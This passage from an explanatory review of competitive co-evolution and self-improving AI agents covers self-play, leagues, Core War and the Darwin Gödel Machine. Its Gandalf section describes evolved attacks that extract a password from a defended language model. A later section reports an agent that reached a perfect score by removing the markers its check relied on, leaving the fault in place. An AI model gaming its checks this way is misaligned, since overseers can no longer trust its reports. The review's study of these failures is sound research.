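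A better test uses opponents from a separate run. Miconi and Channon took two runs, each with two populations, and tested every sampled champion against the 150 champions of the other three populations. Several champions had beaten every opponent in their own run. Two of these won nearly all 150 contests, but others did much worse. One population included champions with perfect records in their own run, yet it performed worse than a population from the other run in which no champion had a perfect record, apparently because its rivals had been easier to beat.

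*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale. It compared four methods of choosing opponents for simulated predator and prey robots, with ten runs of each. The 40 best predators then faced the 40 best prey. Predators scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores for quicker catches. Predators trained against a simple hall of fame averaged 0.28, while those from a method called Generalist averaged 0.57. Generalist uses something like an outside test during evolution too, regularly testing new robots against opponents they have not trained on and keeping only those that outperform existing robots.

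Opponents from other runs are still only a sample of possible opponents. All of these robots had the same bodies, type of neural network and arena, so they could share a weakness that none of them exploits. Human-written opponents, which Kumar and colleagues used to test their Core War programs, reduce this risk because they come from a different process.

### What Elo ratings leave out

It is tempting to summarise a tournament with one number for each player. The best-known method is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If players i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the expected share of wins for i is

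Eᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

Equal ratings therefore predict 50 per cent, and a lead of 147 points predicts 70 per cent.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 of 100 games. Each player wins 70 games against one opponent and 30 against the other, or 100 out of 200. The best-fitting ratings are therefore equal and predict a 50 per cent chance of winning in every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for all three pairs. Three identical players would also have equal ratings, so the ratings don't show how much the choice of opponent matters here.

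Ratings can also rise while a population cycles through the same strategies. Suppose a run starts with A, and each newcomer plays only the champion it replaces. C replaces A and is rated 147 points higher. B then replaces C, and a new A replaces B, each rated another 147 points higher. The second A is now rated about 442 points above the first. The formula predicts that it will win 93 per cent of their games, but they are the same strategy, so each will win half.

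Researchers can measure progress by playing the missing matches between champions and publishing the full table of results, then counting the cycles directly. Kumar and colleagues counted every cycle of three champions, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. They found 77 per cent fewer such cycles when new programs evolved against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one.

### Exploitability

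Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could win against a strategy. For a symmetric game without draws, the exploitability of strategy x is

max over y of P(y beats x) − 50 per cent.

In the example above, C wins 70 per cent of its games against A, so A has an exploitability of 20 percentage points. B and C are equally exploitable, so a population that moves between the three strategies makes no progress on this measure. If no other strategies exist, an equal mixture of the three is the Nash equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero.

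Exploitability and average performance can rank players differently. Miconi imagines an individual A that beats every opponent except Z, while Z beats only A. On average, A is far better than Z. But if Z always beats A, A has the worst possible exploitability, the same as a player that loses to everyone. Which measure matters more depends on the use. One reliable attack may make a security program useless, whereas a game-playing program may still be very good if it rarely meets the one opponent that beats it.

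The best response is also hard to find. In a large game, researchers usually have to train an opponent specifically to beat the strategy, and a better opponent might succeed where that one fails. The result is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the strategy can be beaten. The robots in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* show why the search is worthwhile. One of the Generalist predators was effective against most prey, but one prey robot could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth.

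### Whole populations instead of champions

A champion may be a poor representative of its generation. In one of Miconi and Channon's runs, a strong new opponent appeared, and the creature that lost to it least badly became the other population's champion, even though it performed badly against many other opponents. A plot of champions' performance would show a sudden collapse, even if the population still contained better all-round creatures.

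Members of a population can also have complementary strengths. When Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written programs, the specialists together beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. The higher figure is useful only if someone can choose the right specialist for each opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each population as a player in a game. Each player chooses the best mixture of its members without knowing which member the other will use. Suppose one population contains A, B and C from the Elo example, and the other contains only A and B. Both do best by using A two thirds of the time; for the remaining third, the larger population uses C and the smaller one uses B. The larger population then wins about 57 per cent of games, although A, B and C all have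 the same Elo rating.

### What a claim of sustained improvement needs

Measuring progress first requires an outside standard, such as opponents from other runs or opponents written by human programmers. Researchers should not use these opponents to choose their algorithm's settings, or the test gradually becomes part of the training.

Methods also need to be compared after equal amounts of computation. Miconi points out a flaw in letting all the champions from one method play all the champions from another. Suppose one method always produces individuals that beat half of all opponents, while a second starts with individuals that beat nobody and eventually produces ones that beat everybody. If the second method has enough weak early champions, it can win fewer contests overall despite its better final result. Miconi therefore compares champions that the two methods produced after the same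 number of contests.

Miconi applied this to fighting creatures, with 14 runs of each method and 200,000 contests per run. Adding three recent champions from an archive to the current opponent eventually gave significantly better results than using three current champions. In the short term, however, archives seemed to do worse, so a comparison that stopped early could have favoured using only current champions.

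Several independent runs are necessary because one run may succeed by luck. Scores can vary widely even when the methods' averages differ clearly. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, the standard deviation of predator scores was about 0.4 for every method, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Finally, performance must still be rising at the end of a long run. With the standard algorithm in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, predators stopped making global progress about halfway through the run, and prey stopped at generation 120,000. A researcher who had ended the experiment at generation 70,000 could have reported that both were still improving.

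*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* comes close to meeting all these requirements. It used opponents from separate runs, ten runs per method and the same 75 billion simulation steps for every run. Its Generalist robots also improved throughout the experiment. But only champions from the last 40 generations faced opponents from other runs, so the evidence for continued improvement comes from tournaments within each run. The study does not show whether progress would continue without limit.

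### When a benchmark fills up

A fixed set of opponents stops being useful once a population beats all of them. The score then stays at 100 per cent whether the population has stopped improving or is still improving rapidly. Even a decline could go unnoticed if the population can still beat every opponent in the set.

Win rate against a fixed opponent also becomes misleading before it reaches 100 per cent. Under the Elo formula, a rise from 50 to 51 per cent corresponds to 7 rating points, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent corresponds to about 122. Progress can therefore look slower simply because the win rate has little room left to rise. Small differences near the top are also hard to measure, since a player with a true win rate of 98 per cent will often win 99 or 100 games out of 100.

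Harder opponents make the test informative again, but a score of 60 per cent against the new set cannot be compared directly with 99 per cent against the old one. Researchers also need to test saved champions from earlier generations against the new set. If the old champions score 20 per cent and the latest ones 60, the population has improved. If both score 60, it has not improved against those opponents, even if every new champion beat the one before it.

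## How far has competition carried learning systems?

Nolfi and Floreano's robots had very small neural networks and evolved for 100 generations. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run contests with much larger networks and far more computing power. Most of these networks learn by reinforcement learning rather than evolving in the strict sense. A training algorithm makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Opponents usually come from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play had already worked very well in backgammon and Go. It was less clear whether competition could also lead agents to skills that nobody had written into the rules.

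### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world in the OpenAI-led project *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders gained a point while no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither team earned anything for using a box or a ramp.

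The agents went through six strategies:

1. Hiders run away and seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build.
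5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and "surf" it to the shelter.
6. Hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Surfing worked because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it took the box along. The agents also found other flaws in the simulated physics. Competing agents can therefore find possibilities that the designers did not know they had created, though a loophole in a simulator may have no use elsewhere.

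When the researchers randomised the world less, fewer of the six strategies appeared. The agents needed 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy with 64,000 short pieces of play in each training update, while training with 16,000 or 8,000 pieces never converged.

Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the possible strategies in this world are limited and that agents would probably not get past the sixth. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing left to climb on or move. In practice the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because a team of one or two often ran out of time. The researchers fixed the game, reward, objects and physics, and the agents invented ways to use them.

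Six strategies in a row are clear evidence of novelty within the game, but it is less clear whether the agents became more capable in general. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five other tasks in the same physical world and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved behind a wall. They also took slightly longer than agents trained from scratch to reach the same final score at building a shelter around an object, even though hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the original game for the agents to reuse them.

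*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents based on foundation models, which are large models already trained on vast amounts of general data. After each round, the agents write what they have learned in a "playbook", which the next agents inherit and refine. The developers report that ramp use and shelter-building appeared within a handful of games, and that the agents learned from 4 rounds, whereas a conventional system needed millions. The two are not directly comparable, because a pretrained model already has some knowledge of ramps and shelters, and its training data may include descriptions of OpenAI's well-known experiment. The speed is impressive as an application of existing knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how fast competition can produce new strategies.

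### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues presented in 2019, plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. An agent that trains only against its latest rival can forget how to beat earlier ones, as Nolfi and Floreano's robots did. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey of systems whose parts adapt to one another, describe three kinds of opponent in AlphaStar's training league:

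- Main agents are the players that the league is meant to improve.
- Exploiters look for weaknesses in other agents.
- Past versions stay in the league so that the main agents do not forget how to beat them.

Suppose a main agent defends badly against an early attack. An exploiter can learn to win with that attack alone, even if it would lose to any player who survived the opening. The main agent then loses often enough to learn a defence. Saved copies of the exploiter stay in the league, so the defence remains useful after the exploiter has moved on to another weakness. The league includes opponents whose only purpose is to reveal faults, which a hall of fame does not, so its training includes a rough search for exploitable weaknesses.

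AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank for human players. This is an outside standard of improvement, since the human players were not part of the league AlphaStar trained in. The game and the goal of winning also came from outside the league, and the developers assigned the roles in it and decided when training ended. A league can help an agent master a game, but it does not give the agent a new game to play afterward.

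Researchers have since used similar leagues to make language models safer. Zong and colleagues describe a system that trains a defending model against a varied population of attacking models, so that it does not adapt to only one style of attack. Another system, AdvEvo-MARL, trains attackers against a team of agents that must resist them while doing their ordinary work.

### POET and the count of solved environments

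Hide-and-seek and StarCraft agents change, but their worlds follow the same rules from beginning to end. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the environments as well. Its environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own agent. The algorithm repeats four steps:

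1. Copy an existing course and change it slightly.
2. Discard the new course if it is too easy or too hard for the current agents, or too similar to earlier courses.
3. Train each agent on its own course.
4. Test agents on one another's courses, and copy an agent to a new course if it does better there than the present one.

The fourth step lets an agent learn a skill on one course that later proves useful on another. Agents in POET compete for places on the courses, and the algorithm chooses which new courses to keep based on which ones the agents can manage. This is not a contest in the ordinary sense, because no course is rewarded when an agent fails.

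In 2020 the team added a way to measure whether the process was still going. It counts the environments that were new when the algorithm created them and that an agent later solved. If a run proposes 50 courses, 30 of them are new and of suitable difficulty, and agents eventually solve 20 of those, the count is 20. Courses that no agent can solve do not raise the count, nor do copies of an easy course. The count can never fall, so a stalled run appears as a flat line.

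Unlike a win rate or a tally of new forms, this count requires both novelty and improvement. But a course that differs only slightly from earlier ones adds as much to the count as one that demands a new skill. People also wrote the rules for what is new enough and what counts as solved. In Taylor's terms, a steadily rising count could consist entirely of exploratory novelty. The walker's body and its task of crossing the course stayed fixed, so it could never face a different kind of problem.

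Later systems are mostly designed to enlarge the range of possible environments. According to Zong and colleagues, LLM-POET uses a language model to generate environments, and COvolve uses one to write the code for both game levels and the agents' controllers. OMNI-EPIC also filters new environments by how interesting they are. Code can describe far more worlds than a list of terrain settings. But a filter for interest brings back the problem Packard and colleagues had with the word "interesting", because the result depends on what a model treats as interesting.

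### Language models that write the players

A language model can also write the competitors, as in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), where each player is a short program that chooses its moves. The model did not learn anything during the experiment, so all the improvement was in the programs. A language model can make larger changes than random mutation can. For example, it can rewrite a player that runs in circles to predict where its opponent will go next, while a mutation may only alter the player slightly.

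The first game was Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower evader that can turn at once. The pursuer has 1,000 time steps to catch the evader. Each run started with one simple human-written program per side and ended when there were 250 per side. Dharna and colleagues compared four methods:

- The basic method keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it, given its score against the other side.
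- Novelty search asks the model for programs unlike the existing ones.
- The quality-diversity method keeps every program that is really new, and otherwise keeps the better of the new program and its closest relative.
- The control asks for another program without giving the model any results.

The quality-diversity method works much like MAP-Elites, except that it uses a language model to judge what is new, so nobody has to choose the axes of a grid.

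The methods produced a wide range of techniques. Some pursuers planned ahead with tree search, and some evaders steered by imaginary obstacles. The best programs from the quality-diversity method matched or beat the human-written ones. But the differences between the methods' champions were small enough to be due to chance, and even the control produced strong pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned these techniques from textbooks and published code. The Car Tag results are therefore good evidence that a language model can write varied players, but weak evidence that competition improved them.

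The second game, Gandalf, was a clearer test of this. An attacking program tries to get a secret password out of a language model protected by one of seven levels of defence. Feedback clearly mattered. At the third and fourth levels, which check the model's answer for the password, the control's attackers had a median success rate of 15 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the quality-diversity method. At the fifth and sixth levels, which check the attacker's request, the control never succeeded, while the quality-diversity method succeeded in 100 and 90 per cent of attempts respectively.

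No method got past the seventh level, which combines the four previous defences. One attack is to request the password as numbers, with 3, 1, 20 standing for "cat". This gets past a filter that looks for the password in the answer, but a filter on requests stops it because the request for a secret word is not disguised. Other attacks disguised the request but received the password in plain text, and no single program disguised both the request and the password.

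These attackers faced defences that never changed. Dharna and colleagues then evolved defenders against 18 of the successful attackers, and within ten rounds the new defences stopped all 18. Even the control achieved this. The two sides had completed one exchange of attack and defence, and the researchers expected further exchanges to need better models or methods. People had fixed both games and the number of programs, and had written the original defences. The Gandalf results show novelty and improvement but not an arms race, which would require the attackers to respond to the new defences.

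### Digital Red Queen

The Core War experiment by Kumar and colleagues ran for more rounds and tested the programs against human-written opponents from outside the run. In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors share a memory, the core, which is a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The warriors start at random places and take turns executing one instruction. A process that executes a DAT instruction dies, and a warrior with no processes left is out. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including their opponents' code, which Ray did not allow in Tierra. Human players have developed three classic tactics: scattering DAT instructions through memory, copying the warrior's own code, and scanning for an enemy before attacking it.

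Kumar and colleagues score a warrior by how long it survives and how few others survive with it. A battle with N warriors lasts up to 80,000 steps and is worth N points, spread evenly over the steps. At each step, the surviving warriors share that step's points equally. If two warriors fight and one dies after 20,000 steps, the loser ends with 0.25 points and the winner with 1.75. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point.

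Each round's new champion, wₜ, is the program with the best average score in battles that include all the earlier champions, w₀ to wₜ₋₁:

wₜ = the program w that maximises E[Fitness(w; w₀, …, wₜ₋₁)].

The earlier champions do not change. This makes the experiment simpler than full coevolution, in which all the competitors would adapt at once. Kumar and colleagues leave full coevolution for future work.

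The mutations come from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its prompt contains a short manual for Redcode, the language of Core War, and the code of one warrior, with a request to change the code in ways that might improve it. The prompt includes no battle results. The simulator tests the changed warrior, and MAP-Elites determines whether to keep it. Random changes could in principle replace the model's, but most would produce programs that do not work. Larger models brought no significant improvement in early tests. Variety mattered more. When the researchers made all the warriors compete for a single cell of the archive, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

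#### Specialists against human programs

The first experiment produced the specialists described earlier, each from a single round of 1,000 steps against one human-written warrior. Together they defeated or tied with 283 of the 294 human-written warriors, and defeated 89.1 per cent outright. A typical specialist, however, defeated or tied with only about 28 per cent.

Evolution still achieved far more than the language model did alone. A warrior the model wrote in one attempt defeated 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average, and a set produced by a best-of-eight approach together defeated 22.1 per cent. These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of selection, because evolution had 1,000 steps for every opponent. A fairer test would give the model as many independent attempts.

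#### More general programs

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues did 96 runs of many rounds each, starting every run from a different human warrior. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human warriors it defeated or tied with one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds, whether each new warrior had to face one, three or up to ten earlier champions. One warrior they chose as an example defeated 80 per cent of the human warriors and tied with another 4 per cent.

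Selection did not use these human opponents, so they are an outside test of improvement. Later programs could still have inherited some code from a human-written warrior, because each run began with one and the search in every round started from all the earlier champions.

#### Convergence and fading pressure

Kumar and colleagues also found that warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, though their source code did not converge. They described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human opponents, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. They compare this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately by different genetic routes. The convergence in behaviour was weak, visible only across many runs, and it slowed so much that full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

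Part of the convergence may come from measuring a warrior's behaviour by its results against each opponent. Two warriors that each beat 30 per cent of opponents can differ in their results against up to 60 per cent of them, but two that each beat 80 per cent can differ against at most 40 per cent. Better warriors' results must therefore be somewhat more similar, even if the warriors win by different tactics.

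Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run. Kumar and colleagues expected some slowing, because each new champion is a smaller share of the opposition than the last, which weakens the pressure to adapt. A run could therefore settle down while much better programs were still possible. Weaker pressure does not explain why separate runs grew more alike, because it would slow each run without moving it toward the others. Keeping only the latest champion as an opponent would preserve the pressure but bring back the cycles.

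In Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues fixed the game, the score, the archive's axes and the number of rounds. The evolved code improved by an outside standard. New code kept appearing, but its behaviour became less varied, so the case for continuing novelty is weaker than the case for improvement.

### Training language models by self-play

In both Core War and Car Tag, the language model stays the same throughout. Other researchers use self-play to train the model itself. In one design, the model answers questions that already have good reference answers, and the next version learns to favor the reference answers over its predecessor's. The model has less left to learn as its answers become more like the references.

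*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats this kind of self-play as a form of imitation with an upper limit. In its six-round test, a model's average score on four benchmarks levelled off after the third round. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained models to write spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 63.4 to 69.1 per cent over the first four rounds, then stayed about the same.

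In another design, which needs no reference answers, one model sets tasks, another tries to solve them, and both keep training. The task-setter acts like Hillis's parasites, and it raises the same problem of choosing the right difficulty that Cartlidge and Bullock studied. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that self-play did not bring lasting improvement if the task-setter stopped learning or set tasks of the wrong difficulty.

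Self-play of this kind can also make a model worse. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that under an earlier method, R-Zero, a small model's average score on mathematics tests fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. Under the paper's new method, which aims to prevent tasks that only appear varied, the score rose throughout the five rounds to 52.6. This suggests that the decline is not inevitable, but the new method's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

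Model size may affect when progress stops. In *Tool-R0*, smaller models usually peaked around the third of five rounds, while a larger one was still improving at the end. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher that has information the student lacks. Its student models made most of their progress in the first round and gained little or nothing after the second.

*SCOPE* (2026) gives the best evidence of continued gains, because it extended training from three rounds to six and reports every score. Its tasks include research, planning and creative writing.

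| Round | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.7 | |
| 1 | 39.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 43.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

The developers see this as sustainable self-improvement, but the numbers fit an approaching limit just as well. If each later gain were 70 per cent of the one before, all future rounds together would add only about 0.9 points, and the score would never reach 46. Six rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would shrink this way.

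Zong and colleagues combined learning curves from many papers on coevolving agents and found the same pattern of gains shrinking as training went on. Their average probably overstates the gains, because they left out every curve that showed no improvement. Most of the evidence also comes from short runs. Hide-and-seek agents needed 380 million games to discover surfing, so a plateau after three rounds does not rule out a later breakthrough, though these studies give no sign of one.

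In all these experiments, people chose the kind of task, the benchmarks and the number of rounds, and the results are improvements on fixed tests. A solver that learns to solve a harder mathematics problem has improved, but its score does not show whether the task-setter invented a new kind of problem or a harder version of an old one.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer an explanation for the plateaus. They argue that a self-play loop often produces more training data without producing more that the model can learn from. If a solver already knows how to add two-digit numbers, another million such sums are new data but teach it nothing. Based on experiments with a coding task, they propose three remedies: letting the roles of setting, solving and checking tasks strengthen one another in turn, giving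 the model more parameters and computing time as the tasks become richer, and bringing in new information and tasks from outside the loop.

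## Can a population improve its own way of improving?

In most of the experiments so far, the population evolved while the process that produced its variants stayed fixed. Tierra flipped bits at the same rate throughout a run, and the language model that wrote the mutations in Digital Red Queen never changed. If a population could improve this process too, each gain might make the next one easier, and progress might not fade as it did in many of the self-play studies. Researchers have tried simple versions of this, such as letting each candidate inherit its own mutation rate, and much more ambitious ones, such as letting AI agents rewrite the code they use to modify themselves.

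### Inherited mutation rates

Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Berlin from the 1960s, are a family of methods for tuning designs. Each candidate is a list of numbers x together with a step size σ, which determines how far its offspring's numbers can move. Offspring inherit both. The computer first changes the step size and then uses the new one to make the offspring:

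σ′ = σ · exp(τz₀), xᵢ′ = xᵢ + σ′zᵢ.

Each z is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and τ sets how quickly step sizes change. The score depends only on x. But offspring with a very large step usually score badly, and those with a tiny step hardly improve, so useful step sizes tend to survive along with the good candidates they produced. Populations typically take long steps at first and shorter ones as they approach a peak.

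Selection can't favour a mutation rate for improvements it will produce later. Suppose two lineages of programs score equally well. Lineage A copies itself accurately, and 2 per cent of its offspring are broken. Lineage B makes more errors, so 20 per cent of its offspring are broken, but it is ten times as likely to produce an improvement. If the lineages start at equal size, A outnumbers B by almost eight to one after ten generations. B's error rate spreads only if an improvement appears before B dies out and carries the error rate with it in the same genome. Selection therefore favours evolvability only indirectly, through improvements that have already happened. Once a population reaches a fitness peak, where nearly every change is harmful, selection favours accurate copying, even if a higher peak is nearby.

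Jeff Clune, Lenski and colleagues tested this in Avida in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (2008). They measured which mutation rate gave the fastest long-term adaptation, then let the rate evolve, and it settled far below that value. The evolved rate came close to the best one in a simplified landscape where programs never had to get worse before they could get better, but not after the researchers added fitness valleys to it. The path to EQU that Lenski and colleagues traced crossed such a valley, so a population can evolve a mutation rate that makes its most valuable discoveries less likely.

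### Programs that build their own offspring

In Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution, each program contains the instructions that build its offspring, so evolution can change the way programs reproduce rather than just one number. The programs are written in Push, a language Spector designed so that programs can treat code as data and almost any sequence of instructions will run. One program might copy most of itself and change a few instructions, while another might rearrange whole blocks. A method that produces better offspring should spread with the lineage that uses it.

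In systems where programs produce their own offspring, the safest way for a program to have good offspring is to copy itself exactly, but a population of perfect copiers stops evolving. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that earlier systems of this kind had not solved hard problems. They described a new one that could solve at least some, partly because its designers required offspring to differ. Their data suggested that the programs' methods of variation had changed during the runs, but this evidence came from single runs, and the researchers called it anecdotal.

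### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program can search for better code by trying random changes or by using mathematical proof. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It may make a change only after proving that the change is beneficial, which made the idea impractical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect of even a seemingly helpful change, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. Nobody can therefore prove in advance that such a change will help.

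Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their agents are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The model stays frozen, and evolution changes only the program around it. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another that could view or overwrite only whole files. It was the first entry in an archive, and the system then repeated five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
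2. Give another language model the log of a programming task that the parent failed, and ask for one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. Have the parent make this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. Store it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise, discard it.

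The choice of parent favours agents that score well but have few working offspring. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code, the agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four working offspring. An agent that solves 20 per cent of the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.047. If the archive contained only these three agents, the system would choose them as parents about 77, 15 and 7 per cent of the time, respectively. Weak agents therefore keep a small chance of becoming parents. This proved useful because the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

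The system produced 80 new agents on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real Python projects, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The agents gained tools for viewing files by line and replacing exact pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

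Some of these improvements carried over to other language models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5 per cent of tasks with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent. The difference on Polyglot was much smaller, 36.8 per cent compared with 35.6 using the same model, so most of the original gain there may have depended on the model used during evolution.

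#### Which parts mattered

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system, each with one part changed. These scores are from subsets of the benchmarks, on which the first agent scored 20 and 14 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

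The third version is the most relevant here, because its agents improve at programming but never use their new skills to edit other agents. It still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore did not require better editors. The archive made a bigger difference, since the system made almost no progress without it.

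The last 11 points on SWE-bench are evidence that evolved agents were better editors, as is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit. But the parents also differed between the two versions, and more robust parents may be easier to edit without breaking. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The gap of about 10 points is much larger than this deviation, but repeated runs of the other versions would make it more convincing.

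#### The agent that removed its markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like tool use without running the tool. For example, it wrote out a command and a made-up report that all tests had passed.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent could score up to 2 points. The agents could not see the code that checked for the markers while they edited themselves.

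One agent reached 1.67 by recognising some false tool calls and removing them from the text. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had stopped recording the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing even though the fault remained. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code did not prevent it, because the agents could still edit what the check measured.

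### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task will also get better at editing itself. This is plausible when the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would probably not become a better programmer. The agents also could not change the step that produced instructions for each edit, and the researchers had designed that step for coding.

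In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can change any of the program's code, including its own. The archive and the tests work much as before, and the main experiments keep the language model and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

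In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original system, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. Other tasks tested the idea better. In one, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, they wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents evolved on making the robot walk, but in the final test they had to write a reward that would make it raise its body as high as possible. Each score is the median of five runs.

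| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The robot result is more impressive. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, whereas agents from the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. Hyperagents matched the hand-adapted system without anyone rewriting the editing procedure, though they did not beat it by a statistically significant margin on either task.

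The paper-review score exaggerates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would get about half the decisions right. A rise from 0.5 to 0.71 is still progress, but much less than the rise from zero shown in the table.

#### Better editing on a new task

The same study then tested whether hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards had to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Their meta agents could no longer change, so any advantage had to come from what they had already learned.

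Zhang and colleagues measured this with imp@50, the improvement in test score from the first task agent to the best one that a meta agent produces in 50 tries. The transferred hyperagents had an imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original ones. The researchers also transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately to find out which was responsible. The evolved meta agent alone reached 0.620, while the evolved task agent with the original meta agent reached 0.100. This is good evidence that the meta agent itself had improved.

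The hyperagents had acquired habits that are useful for many tasks. One wrote code to record scores across generations and calculate whether they were rising. Another kept notes on earlier attempts. It noted that one version was accurate but rejected too many papers, while a later version was less accurate but better balanced, and it planned to combine the two.

As in paper review, the agents had started at zero because their format was wrong, so part of the new editor's 0.630 came from fixing that. But the format probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the result was close to the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark.

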